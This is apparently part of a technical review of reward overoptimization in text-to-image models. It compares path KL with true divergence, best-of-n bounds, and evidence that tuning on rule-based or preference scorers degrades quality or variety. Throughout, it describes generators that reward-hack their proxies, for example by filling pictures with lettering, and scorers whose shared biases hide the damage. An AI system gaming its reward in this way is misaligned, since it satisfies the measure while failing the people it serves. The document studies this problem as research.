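The path KL also counts changes that leave no trace in the finished pictures. The chain rule for KL divergence splits it into two parts:

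$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{path}}=\mathrm{KL}_{\text{images}}+\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}\text{ between the two models' routes to the same image}\big]$$

The second part cannot be negative, so the path KL is at least as large as the divergence between the images.

The path KL can be much larger than the true divergence between two models' images, as an invented example shows. Suppose an "image" is a single number. The reference model draws $x_1$ from a standard normal distribution and, in one step, adds fresh noise with standard deviation σ. The tuned model reverses the sign of $x_1$ before adding the noise. Both models produce the same distribution of images, so the true divergence is zero. But the mean of the step has shifted by $2x_1$, whose square averages 4, so the path KL is $2/\sigma^2$. That is 4.1 nats when σ is 0.7 and 200 nats when σ is 0.1.

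Reward tuning is unlikely to produce such an extreme case. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026), a paper on generating actions rather than images, compares the divergence between final outputs with the path KL on problems small enough to calculate both. The targets were mixtures of Gaussians in 2, 8 and 16 dimensions. Across 24 settings, the final divergence was between 44% and 99% of the path KL, so the path KL was an informative upper bound.

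But the percentage varied irregularly. In 16 dimensions, one model had a path KL of 1.45 nats and a final divergence of 0.92, while another had a higher path KL, 1.59, but a lower final divergence, 0.70. Some of this may be sampling error, since each estimate used 3,000 samples. If sampling error doesn't explain it, path KL can rank two models in the wrong order. Image generators work in thousands of times as many dimensions, where the percentages could be quite different.

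### How sampler noise changes the number

Because $\sigma_t^2$ is in the denominator, the path KL depends on how much noise the sampler adds as well as on how much the model has changed. Flow-GRPO sets the noise to $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, where $a$ is a noise level that the experimenter chooses. With this choice, the closed form that Liu and colleagues derive for a step of length $\Delta t$ simplifies to

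$$\mathrm{KL}_t=\frac{\Delta t}{2}\left(\frac a2+\frac1a\right)^2\frac{1-t}{t}\,\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

The term $1/a$ comes from comparing the change in velocity with the noise. The term $a/2$ appears because Flow-GRPO corrects the velocity to compensate for the added noise, and that correction depends on the velocity.

The table shows the factor that multiplies the squared velocity change, leaving out $\Delta t/2$.

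| Time $t$ | $a=0.1$ | $a=0.7$ | $a=\sqrt2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (early, mostly noise) | 11.2 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 0.1 (late, nearly finished) | 909 | 28 | 18 |

Moving from $a=0.7$ to $a=0.1$ makes the same change in velocity add about 32 times as much to the path KL, at every value of $t$. Flow-GRPO uses 0.7 by default and tries 0.1 as an alternative in its text-rendering experiments. As $a$ approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Two deterministic samplers with different velocities follow different curves from the same starting noise, so almost none of their sequences coincide. Their path KL is therefore infinite, even though the pictures they produce may be very similar.

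Flow-GRPO generates images in 10 noisy steps during training but uses a deterministic 40-step sampler for evaluation. The divergence recorded during training therefore describes a different sampler from the one that produces the evaluated images.

The table also shows that late changes count far more than early ones. A change at $t=0.1$ has 81 times the weight of an equal change at $t=0.9$. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *DiverseGRPO* that early steps matter most for variety. They let groups of pictures share a noisy image up to a chosen step, then measured how different the finished pictures were. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. So a model could lose much of its variety through early changes that add relatively little to the path KL.

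*Adjoint Matching* (2024) introduces a "memoryless" noise schedule, which adds enough randomness that the finished image no longer depends on the starting noise. In Flow-GRPO's notation, this schedule corresponds to $a=\sqrt2$, where $(a/2+1/a)^2$ reaches its minimum of 2. If tuning produces the velocity field that ideal flow-matching training would give for the new distribution of images, the path KL at this noise level equals the divergence between the tuned and starting models' images. Under the same assumption, the path KL is 58% higher than that divergence at $a=0.7$ and about 50 times as large at $a=0.1$.

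But training on a reward does not guarantee an exact velocity field. According to *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026), training with any other noise schedule ties the tuned model to that schedule. Sampling with a different amount of noise may then change the model's distribution of images, so these two figures are only rough guides.

Papers also differ in how they combine the steps. Flow-GRPO's training objective averages the divergence over the steps, so with 10 steps the path total is 10 times that average. *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (2025) gives each step its own weight. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) penalizes the plain squared difference between the two networks' noise predictions, which is not in nats. Stable Diffusion 1.4 did best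 with a penalty weight of 0.1, while the larger Stable Diffusion XL gave good pictures at 10. Any of these measures can help to track a single run, but values from different papers can't be compared directly.

### Best-of-n has the same KL divergence for text and images

Best-of-n selection avoids these problems because its divergence depends only on how the scorer ranks the outputs. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves that selection multiplies the reference model's probability density at an output $y$ by $nF(y)^{n-1}$, where $F(y)$ is the share of the reference model's outputs that score no higher than $y$. The picture's unknown density cancels when the density after selection is divided by the density before it, so the formula from the text studies, $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, also applies to pictures. When outputs tie in score, the formula is still only an upper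 bound, which Mroueh (2024) proved for a broad class of generators in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* notes that this class includes diffusion models.

The formula gives 1.84 nats for the best of 16 images, 3.17 for the best of 64 and 4.55 for the best of 256. Gao and colleagues went up to about 10 nats with text, and reaching that distance with images would take 60,000 per prompt. On their preferred scale, the square root of KL divergence, the best of 256 covers about two-thirds of that range. An image curve that is still rising at n = 256 could therefore fall later.

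The formula is less accurate for rule-based rewards because they produce many ties. Suppose a reward only records whether a picture passes a test, and 63% of the reference model's pictures pass, which is the average score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval before tuning. However large n is, selection can only discard the failures, so the divergence levels off at $\ln(1/0.63)$, or 0.46 nats. At n = 256, the formula overstates the divergence about tenfold. Learned scorers such as PickScore return finely graded numbers, so ties are rare and the formula should be almost exact.

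### What papers plot instead

Many image papers plot training steps instead of KL divergence. How far a model moves in one step depends on the learning rate and the number of images per update, as well as on the method. Even within Flow-GRPO, raising the noise level from 0.1 to 0.7 made reward rise faster. If one run peaks at step 1,000 and another at step 3,000, the first model may simply have been learning faster.

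Other papers use the proxy reward itself instead of a distance. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) plots prompt alignment and diversity against the proxy reward, first with the LAION aesthetic predictor and then with HPSv2. The plots show how much alignment and diversity each method loses to reach a given score. ReFL and DRaFT, for example, reached high aesthetic scores, but their alignment and diversity fell sharply.

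A plot with proxy reward on the horizontal axis does not show drift that leaves that reward unchanged. If the score stops rising while the model keeps changing, many different checkpoints land at nearly the same horizontal position. Each scorer also has its own scale, so a one-point gain on ImageReward cannot be compared with a one-point gain on PickScore.

The Fréchet distance comes closer to a measure of drift, because it compares the tuned model's pictures with the reference model's. A neural network turns each picture into a list of features, and the distance compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

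$$\mathrm{FD}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

With a single feature, this distance reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the reference model's feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The distance is 1 for a tuned model that shifts the mean to 1 and keeps the standard deviation at 1, but also for one that keeps the mean at 0 and always produces the same picture. A change of style, which may fit the preference data, can therefore have the same distance as a complete collapse in variety.

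Jena and colleagues propose a spectral distance, which compares only how widely image features spread along their main directions and ignores shifts in the mean. They also plot recall, which measures how much of the reference model's range the tuned model still covers. Both measures depend on what the feature network detects and on having enough pictures. Their comparison uses 50 pictures for each of 40 prompts, or 2,000 in all, to estimate the spread of 2,048 features. Pooling pictures across prompts can also partly hide a loss of variety within each prompt, because zebra pictures differ from teapot pictures even if all the zebras look the same.

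DreamSim diversity looks at one prompt at a time. DreamSim is a network trained to match people's judgments of how similar two pictures look. As Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, define it, the measure is the average of one minus the similarity between pairs of pictures:

$$\mathrm{Div}=\mathbb E\big[1-z(x)^\top z(x')\big]$$

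Here $z(x)$ is the picture's list of features, scaled to length one. The measure is zero if every seed gives the same picture, so it is well suited to detecting diversity collapse. But it doesn't compare the tuned model with the reference model. If tuning replaces varied photographs with equally varied drawings, DreamSim diversity stays the same even though the model has moved far from the reference.

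Passaro and colleagues also define the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares typical distances within each set of pictures with distances between the sets. With a suitable distance function, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so both a shift in style and a loss of variety can increase it. The researchers calculate it directly on compressed images, without a feature network, and use it as one of several penalties on the image distribution itself. However, its values are not in nats and depend on the distance function.

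### Which comparisons with text are possible

Whether the gold reward peaks does not depend on which quantity is on the horizontal axis, as long as that quantity increases throughout the run. The checkpoints stay in the same order, and only their horizontal spacing changes. For a single method with fixed settings, even a plot against training steps can show whether the gold reward rises and then falls, how high it gets and how much of the gain is later lost, all of which can be compared with the text results.

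The position of the peak in nats cannot be measured the same way for images, because it depends on $a$. If the gold reward peaks at a path KL of 3 nats with $a=0.7$, the same change in velocity would measure 96 nats with $a=0.1$. Neither figure can be compared with the peak of a language model tuned with PPO. Even among text results, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization done by different methods.

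If the path KL were always the same multiple of the divergence between images, both of Gao and colleagues' formulas would keep their form, because rescaling $d$ changes only α and β. In the small-scale measurements, however, the multiple varies from model to model, so how well a formula fits the path KL is weak evidence about the underlying curve. The upper limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ in the law from Aouad and colleagues still holds when the path KL replaces K, because the path KL is never smaller than K, but the limit becomes looser.

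Plots of gold reward against proxy reward don't require KL divergence for either kind of model. They need a common scale, which experimenters can get by subtracting the reference model's average score and dividing by the spread of its scores. Gao and colleagues found that PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike on such plots, so these plots are a reasonable way to compare image methods whose path KLs have different meanings.

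Best-of-n allows the most direct comparison, because the same n gives the same distance in nats for text and images as long as tied scores are rare. An experiment that selected from several thousand images per prompt could test the formula $d(\alpha-\beta d)$ on the same axis as the text results.

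## Does a second scorer's rating rise and then fall?

Whether a second scorer's rating rises and then falls depends on the proxy and on the second scorer. When researchers tune an image generator on object counting or text rendering without a KL penalty, scorers of image quality rate it below the starting model by the end. When they tune it on one preference scorer, other preference scorers often still rate it above the starting model at the end of the run. In the most careful experiment so far, best-of-n selection shows almost no decline up to 128 images per prompt. Most published ratings come from the end of a run, so the fall is much better documented than the rise before it.

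### Tuning on rules

Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO in three runs, each with a different reward and no KL penalty. GenEval accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.95 in one run, and text-rendering accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.93 in another. The third run used PickScore. They then generated images for DrawBench, a varied set of prompts for testing general ability, and rated them with five scorers. One scorer, DeQA, is a multimodal language model that rates distortion and damaged texture.

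| Judge | Before tuning | Tuned on GenEval | Tuned on text rendering | Tuned on PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 5.39 | 4.93 | 5.13 | 6.15 |
| DeQA | 4.07 | 2.77 | 3.66 | 4.16 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 21.16 | 21.79 | 23.56 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 2.94 | 3.15 | 3.57 |

All five ratings fell after tuning on either rule-based reward. The ImageReward rating fell by 0.43 after tuning on GenEval, which corresponds, under ImageReward's formula, to a 61% chance that a person would prefer the starting model's picture.

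*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reran Flow-GRPO, also without a KL penalty, as the baseline for the fix it proposes. Its gold score is the average of the HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward ratings, each divided by the starting model's rating, so the starting model scores 1.00. The average was 0.84 after 1,860 steps on GenEval and 0.88 after 480 steps on text rendering, and all three ratings fell in both runs. The paper also tuned another generator, FLUX.1-dev, with a similar method called DanceGRPO. The average for that model ended at 0.88 after tuning on GenEval and 0.96 after tuning on text rendering.

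The direction of these changes is more informative than their size. Only the gaps between ImageReward scores have meaning, so a point could be added to every score, which would change the 0.84 to about 0.87. The two papers also share five authors and much of the training set-up, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experiments. However, *GARDO* (2025) reports the same problem with text rendering, where Flow-GRPO raised the reward but lowered image quality.

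The damage is visible in the images. In the text-rendering run, lettering took up more and more of each image until the scene around it had almost disappeared. DanceGRPO's images developed horizontal and vertical stripes. Wang and colleagues also examined the damaged model's predictions during denoising and found that it settled on a bare layout in the early, noisy steps, such as a dog and a table with no surroundings. In the last steps, it failed to refine details and left noise behind.

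These falls differ from those in the text experiments, where the proxy was trained to predict the gold model's preferences, so both scores were meant to measure the same thing. GenEval wasn't designed to measure how sharp or attractive a picture is. The loss of quality shows that training worsened something the reward left out, but the reward may still have tracked what it was built to measure.

The gains persist on that narrower target. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, tested a public Flow-GRPO model, tuned on GenEval with a small KL penalty, on 398 new prompts. The two automatic judges were an object detector and a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about pictures), neither of which was used in the tuning. Both judges passed 68.0% of the tuned model's pictures, compared with 41.2% of the starting model's. People also found a large improvement. They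 judged a single picture from the tuned model correct for 79.1% of prompts, the same rate at which they found at least one correct picture among eight from the starting model.

Tuning on one rule can still lower the score on another. In the GRPO-Guard baselines, tuning on text rendering lowered GenEval accuracy from 0.63 to 0.52, but tuning on GenEval left text-rendering accuracy almost unchanged.

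### Does quality improve before it declines?

Wang and colleagues tracked PickScore as a gold score during the GenEval and text-rendering runs. They describe a continuous decline once overoptimization sets in, and in their sample pictures the damage appears around the middle of training. They also write that a proxy typically tracks the true objective only for a short period. This suggests an early peak, but their tables give only the end points, which cannot show whether the gold score rose before it fell.

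Runs that used a KL penalty to stay close to the reference model provide a little more evidence. After such a run on GenEval, Liu and colleagues measured an ImageReward score of 1.03, compared with 0.87 for the starting model and 0.44 for the run without a penalty. UnifiedReward scores followed the same order, but the aesthetic and DeQA ratings were slightly below the starting model's even with the penalty. Some scorers' ratings therefore rise at a short distance from the reference model and fall below the starting level at a longer one, while others' ratings are lower at both distances.

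A short calculation shows when a rise should occur. With $\lambda=1/\beta$, ideal tuning under a KL penalty weights pictures by $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the proxy reward. As the penalty weakens, $\lambda$ grows and the average gold reward $g$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb E_\lambda[g]=\mathbb E_\lambda[g\,r]-\mathbb E_\lambda[g]\,\mathbb E_\lambda[r]=\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(g,r)$$

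The gold reward rises as long as pictures with higher proxy rewards also tend to have higher gold rewards, and it falls once that relationship reverses. The relationship has to hold among the tuned model's current pictures, so a scorer's accuracy on the starting model's pictures can predict the beginning of the curve but not the rest. The proxy reward keeps rising because its covariance with itself is a variance, which cannot be negative.

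Correctness and PickScore seem to be weakly positively related at the start. When Bhatnagar used PickScore to choose among 16 pictures from the starting model, the share of correct pictures rose from 41.2% to 46.5%. Covariance is symmetric, so light tuning on correctness should also raise PickScore a little. This prediction is rough because real training does not follow the ideal path and Bhatnagar's judges apply a different test from the GenEval reward.

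The relationship could reverse once most pictures contain the right objects. After that, much of the remaining difference in reward may depend on how easily the detector finds them, which favours plain scenes with isolated objects. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, saw pictures of this kind when they tuned Janus-Pro on the object detector Grounding DINO. The detector's reward rose steadily over about 3,000 steps, while the ratings from HPS (the family of scorers that includes HPSv2), the aesthetic predictor and DeQA fell. The same thing happened when they tuned on a multimodal language model that checks whether a picture matches its prompt. Janus-Pro is autoregressive, meaning it generates a picture token by token, as a language model generates text, so the conflict between matching the prompt and looking good also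 occurs outside diffusion models.

Hong and colleagues got a different result on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates pictures made from prompts that require world knowledge. Tuning the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro on the detector raised GPT-4o's aesthetic rating from 0.38 to 0.44 and its realism rating from 0.36 to 0.41. The prompts were different, so this doesn't directly contradict the falling scores during training, but it does show that a decline under three scorers doesn't guarantee a decline under a fourth.

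### One preference scorer judged by others

Ratings from other preference scorers did not fall when models were tuned on PickScore. In Liu and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, ratings from all four other scorers rose after tuning. In the GRPO-Guard baselines, the average of the three gold ratings reached 1.16 after 1,020 steps, while GenEval also improved to 0.67 and text-rendering accuracy to 0.64.

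A model can finish with a higher gold reward than it started with and still be overoptimized, because the reward may have peaked earlier and lost only part of its gain, as it can on the logarithmic curve from the text studies. A final average of 1.16 could come from a curve that is still rising or from one that peaked at 1.2 and began to fall.

The pictures themselves had clear problems. Wang and colleagues found distorted body proportions and nearly identical faces across random seeds. Liu and colleagues saw the outputs converge on a single style. Scorers that rate one picture at a time cannot detect a loss of variety, but they could have penalized the distorted bodies. Liu and colleagues suggest that their image quality measures held up because those measures overlap with PickScore.

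When Hong and colleagues tuned Janus-Pro on HPS, the HPS and aesthetic ratings rose, but the two scores for matching the prompt fell clearly. PickScore and UnifiedReward showed no consistent upward trend. In the PickScore runs on Stable Diffusion, by contrast, measures of prompt matching improved. The generator, the proxy and the training prompts all differed, so it's unclear which of them was responsible.

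Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS run because its metrics began to collapse soon afterwards. If the HPS score collapsed too, this was a training failure rather than overoptimization, in which the proxy score keeps rising.

GPT-4o's ratings on WISE give a mixed picture of the two sizes of Janus-Pro after tuning on HPS:

| GPT-4o rating | 1B, before | 1B, after | 7B, before | 7B, after |
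|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the prompt | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Realism | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Combined score | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

The smaller model improved on every rating. The larger model's images became more attractive but less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt. Its combined score fell because WISE gives consistency with the prompt a weight of 70% and aesthetic quality only 10%. With equal weights, the score would have risen slightly, from 0.511 to 0.515. The smaller model may have gained more because it started from much lower ratings. In the text experiments, the larger language model also started higher and gained less.

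Other work shows that tuning a generator on a preference scorer can make its images worse by other measures. *VARD* (2025) reports that tuning on HPSv2 by backpropagation often produced very similar, low-fidelity images. Models without a KL penalty tended to lose fidelity as their reward increased. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (2024) reports a trade-off between ImageReward and image fidelity under aggressive tuning. HPSv3 was trained on more human data, with 1.17 million comparisons, but *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that it still favours attractive pictures that don't follow the prompt, which made it a poor training reward.

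Tuning on the LAION aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, sharpens the conflict. Models tuned on it with ReFL and DRaFT lost prompt alignment. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) compares a new method with DDPO and DRaFT on the same predictor. Its sample pictures for those two methods come from the last checkpoint before each run collapsed.

An older paper, *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024), reports contrary evidence. It tunes generators that need only a few denoising steps on either ImageReward or the aesthetic score, then checks the other score. Its proposed method improved that other score for every number of sampling steps, which the paper treats as a sign of minimal overoptimization. But a score can peak and then fall while staying above its starting point, so the result rules out only a decline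 large enough to cancel the whole gain.

### Picking the best of n

Bhatnagar's best-of-n experiment used separate scorers to pick and judge pictures. The picker was a vision-language model asked whether each picture showed what the prompt described, and its score was the probability of "yes". A picture counted as correct only if both automatic judges passed it.

With one picture per prompt, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was correct 41.2% of the time. Picking the best of 16 (1.8 nats) raised this to 58.8%, and picking the best of 32 (2.5 nats) raised it to 60.3%, so accuracy was still rising, but more slowly. Bhatnagar also generated 128 pictures for each of the 156 hardest prompts. Accuracy on these prompts rose from 5.4% to 30.9% and was flat from about 120 pictures per prompt (3.8 nats).

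The only sign of a peak came from the 140 prompts about objects that the GenEval reward doesn't cover. Accuracy was highest at n = 20 and 0.6 percentage points lower at n = 32. That difference amounts to less than one prompt. The method of calculation also makes the end of the curve the least reliable part. Bhatnagar generated $m$ pictures per prompt, ranked them by the picker's score and averaged over every possible set of n. The picture ranked $j$ is the winner in a share of these sets equal to

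$$\binom{m-j}{n-1}\Big/\binom{m}{n}$$

With 32 pictures and n = 16, the picker chooses its top-ranked picture half the time and its second-ranked picture 26% of the time. With n = 32, it always chooses the top-ranked picture, so a mistake in ranking that picture first has twice the effect.

A plateau can also come from a weak picker. On the hard prompts at n = 128, the vision-language model reached 30.9%, while a picker that always found a correct picture when there was one would have reached 76.9%. The model therefore often chose a wrong picture when a correct one was available. This resembles the text experiments in which the gold reward levelled off while the proxy reward kept rising.

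Bhatnagar cites an earlier result with a much larger n, in which picking the best of 2,048 pictures from the generator SANA 1.5 raised its GenEval score from 0.81 to 0.96. A vision-language model again did the picking. If ties were rare, this is a distance of 6.6 nats, or about four-fifths of the range Gao and colleagues covered for text on their square-root scale. GenEval, the gold score here, was still well above its starting value at that distance, but two scores are not enough to tell whether it had been higher at a smaller n.

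In the same data, on prompts about objects the GenEval reward covers, tuning the model on that reward worked better than using it to pick the best of 16 pictures. The starting model's pictures were correct 27.2% of the time, compared with 43.2% for the picked pictures and 54.6% for single pictures from the tuned model. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold reward than best-of-n. For images, the advantage depends heavily on the prompt. When people compared the tuned model's pictures with those the vision-language model picked from 16, the tuned model did far better on prompts that asked for one object beside or above another, but about equally well on the rest.

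Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, found that tuned models' advantage over untuned ones could shrink or even reverse when both generated many pictures per prompt. They argue that reinforcement learning can improve typical pictures while making excellent ones rarer. According to Bhatnagar, they picked pictures with the same metric they used for evaluation, so their result concerns what the tuned model can still produce and cannot show a picker being misled. In Bhatnagar's own tests with a perfect picker, the tuned model's lead shrank from 26.8 points with one picture to 11.8 points with 32, but did not reverse.

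Selecting images by one scorer's rating lowers a second scorer's rating when the two reward different qualities. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) reports that searching too hard for a high aesthetic score lowered CLIPScore, a CLIP-based measure of how well an image matches its prompt, and that searching too hard for a high CLIPScore lowered the aesthetic score. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) finds the same conflict with an autoregressive generator. On prompts that combine several objects and attributes, the problem was smallest when images were selected with ImageReward or a vision-language model.

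The first of these papers also contains the clearest turning point. Its experiment generated pictures of ImageNet categories, such as dog breeds, and kept the starting noise that led to the highest classifier score. The Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier recognizes pictures confidently, improved throughout. But FID, a Fréchet distance from real photographs, suddenly worsened after a certain number of search rounds. FID also worsens when pictures become less varied, so each individual picture may still have looked good.

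Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) tested several combinations of picker and judge in *Flash-BoN*. They made many quick drafts with the generator Wan 2.1, picked one and then finished it at full quality. When the same scorer picked and judged, the score rose over that of a single picture by 270% for ImageReward, 40% for HPSv3 and 26% for VQAScore (a vision-language model's probability of answering "yes"). When general vision-language models picked, every judge's score rose by 6% to 14%.

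Rawal and colleagues suspect that ImageReward is especially prone to overoptimization, partly because its scores levelled off almost at once. The evidence for this is weak. ImageReward's zero point is arbitrary, so a percentage gain can look enormous when the starting score is low. A plateau in the score used to pick images also doesn't show whether a second scorer's rating fell.

Their experiments do show a simpler reason why some best-of-n curves flatten, which is that many drafts get the same score. When a vision-language model rated drafts from 1 to 10, more than 80% of prompts had a tie for the highest score, and for about 30% of prompts at least 20 drafts shared it. The choice among tied drafts is random, so generating more of them adds little selection pressure. The formula for the distance in nats then overestimates it, and a flat curve may mean only that the model's ratings no longer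 separate the top drafts.

A better scorer becomes more valuable as n, the number of pictures it picks from, grows. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), reward models picked from up to 50 pictures, and the result was scored with GenEval. The paper's new scorer led the strongest existing one by a margin that was within sampling error at small n and widened as n increased. This agrees with the text experiments, where better proxies could withstand more optimization.

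### No fitted curve for images

As of December 2026, no published image study appears to train proxies on a synthetic gold scorer and fit the formulas from the text experiments. The image papers show curves against training steps, proxy reward or n, but don't estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$. So nobody seems to have measured how the peak for images changes with the size of the scorer or the amount of preference data.

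The available best-of-n results are too few to fill the gap. Bhatnagar's gains of 17.5 points at n = 16 and 19.1 points at n = 32 give $\alpha\approx17.9$ and $\beta\approx3.7$ in the best-of-n formula, $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, which would put the peak near n = 1,000. But a formula with two coefficients can always fit two measurements, so this doesn't test the formula. The estimate is also extremely unstable, so results up to n = 32 provide very little information about where a decline would begin. The peak would move to about n = 120 if the gain at n = 32 were half a point lower, and to about n = 600,000 if it were half a point higher.

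A proper test would copy the design of the text experiments. A large preference scorer would be the gold model, and smaller scorers trained on its labels would select from thousands of pictures per prompt. The gold and proxy scores would then have the same target, unlike GenEval and ImageReward scores.

Autoregressive generators such as Janus-Pro would allow the same test for reinforcement learning, because they give each sequence of image tokens an exact probability, as language models do for text. Hong and colleagues plotted their results against training steps, but researchers could use the same kind of run to find the KL divergence, in nats, at which the gold reward peaks.

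## Can the second scorer be trusted as the judge?

In the text experiments, the gold reward model was right by definition. The proxies learned from its labels, so any gap between its scores and theirs was the proxies' error. But when ImageReward or HPSv2 judges a tuned image generator, it only estimates human preferences, as the proxy does, and images that exploit the proxy's flaws may exploit the judge's too.

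The covariance rule for ideal tuning shows when this happens. Write the judge's score as $g=q+e$, where $q$ is the quality that people would find in a picture and $e$ is the judge's error. As the KL penalty weakens, the judge's average rating changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb E_\lambda[g]=\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(q,r)+\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(e,r)$$

Suppose that $\mathrm{Cov}(q,r)$ has dropped to −0.2, so further tuning makes the pictures worse. If the judge overrates the same pictures as the proxy and $\mathrm{Cov}(e,r)$ is 0.5, the judge's average rating still rises, at a rate of −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the proxy reward, its average rating follows quality exactly, even if it often misjudges single pictures. A crude judge with independent errors can therefore detect a decline that a more accurate judge with the proxy's errors would miss.

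### Why scorers err together

Many scorers start from the same pretrained network. According to *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025), PickScore and HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2, both use the ViT-H/14 version of CLIP. The LAION aesthetic predictor also works from CLIP's features. If CLIP represents a normal hand and a six-fingered hand in nearly the same way, every scorer built on it will struggle to tell them apart.

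Other scorers are built on different base models. ImageReward uses BLIP, and *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) lists HPSv3 as a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model. This should reduce the overlap, but training on preferences may restore some of it. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* reports that such training weakens visual understanding even in strong vision-language models, so scorers with different base models could lose the same abilities.

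The scorers' training data also overlap. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the public recipe for HPSv3, which mixes its own comparisons with samples from the data behind PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward. When HPSv3 judges a generator tuned on PickScore, it has therefore been trained on some of the same comparisons as PickScore. HPSv2 and ImageReward both drew on DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts and pictures from Stable Diffusion users.

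If two scorers were trained on different data, one may reveal the other's bias. PickScore was trained on prompts that users typed freely into a web app, and *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) warns that tuning a model on PickScore can produce sexual or otherwise unsafe pictures that nobody requested. HPSv2's developers had ChatGPT clean up many of their prompts to reduce such content.

A third cause is that the annotators share tastes. *Guidance Matters* (2026) demonstrates one such taste without reward tuning, by changing the guidance scale. At each denoising step, the sampler predicts the noise with and without the prompt, then amplifies the difference by a factor $\omega$. A larger $\omega$ makes the picture follow the prompt more closely, but eventually causes garish colours and artifacts. As $\omega$ rose from 5.5 to 20 in Stable Diffusion XL, the average HPSv2, ImageReward and CLIPScore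 scores rose. For one prompt, an astronaut riding a horse, HPSv2 rose from 31.5 to 32.6 while the picture visibly deteriorated. PickScore and the aesthetic predictor did not rise over the whole range, although PickScore showed some of the same bias in other comparisons.

The paper then presents a sampling method that exploits this bias. The method randomly blanks out words in the prompt and pushes the picture away from what the altered prompt would produce, which has much the same effect as stronger guidance. On 3,200 prompts, four scorers rated its pictures higher than those made with ordinary guidance. This advantage almost disappeared when the comparison pictures had equally strong guidance.

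| Scorer | Wins against ordinary guidance | Wins against equally strong guidance |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 67% | 47% |
| ImageReward | 61% | 51% |
| PickScore | 55% | 50% |
| CLIPScore | 55% | 47% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 42% | 47% |

A researcher who saw only the middle column might have taken the agreement among four scorers as strong evidence of a better method. The bias can also wrongly suggest that a method is worse. Another method in the comparison removes excess saturation, and HPSv2 scored its pictures higher than those made with ordinary guidance only 18% of the time. The aesthetic predictor scored them higher close to half the time.

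Scorers can also rate a polished picture above one that matches the user's request. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model add instructions for qualities that people usually dislike, such as bad lighting. With a prompt for a dim, noisy picture, HPSv3 gave 0.17 to a picture that followed the instructions and 11.56 to a conventional one that ignored them. It gave Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while polished AI pictures typically get 10 to 15.

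This is partly because of how HPSv3's developers selected their data. Annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, and the developers trained only on pairs for which agreement among annotators exceeded 95%. Guo and colleagues point out that this discards the cases in which tastes differ. The resulting scorer may predict the majority's choice well, but it will barely penalise a generator for drifting towards the majority's favourite style.

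### A loss that single-picture scores miss

Diversity collapse is harder to detect, because even a perfect scorer would miss it. A scorer rates one picture at a time, and the experimenter averages the ratings. Suppose a generator alternates between two good pictures for a prompt, with scores of 1.2 and 1.3, so its average is 1.25. If tuning makes it always produce the better one, the average rises to 1.3, even though a user who asks for ten pictures now gets the same one ten times.

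When Liu and colleagues tuned on PickScore without a KL penalty, the other scorers' ratings rose, but different seeds gave nearly identical pictures. Adding a KL penalty preserved the variety and barely changed the ratings, so a reader could not tell from the scores alone which model had collapsed. ImageReward gave 1.28 with the penalty and 1.24 without it, and DeQA gave 4.22 with it and 4.16 without.

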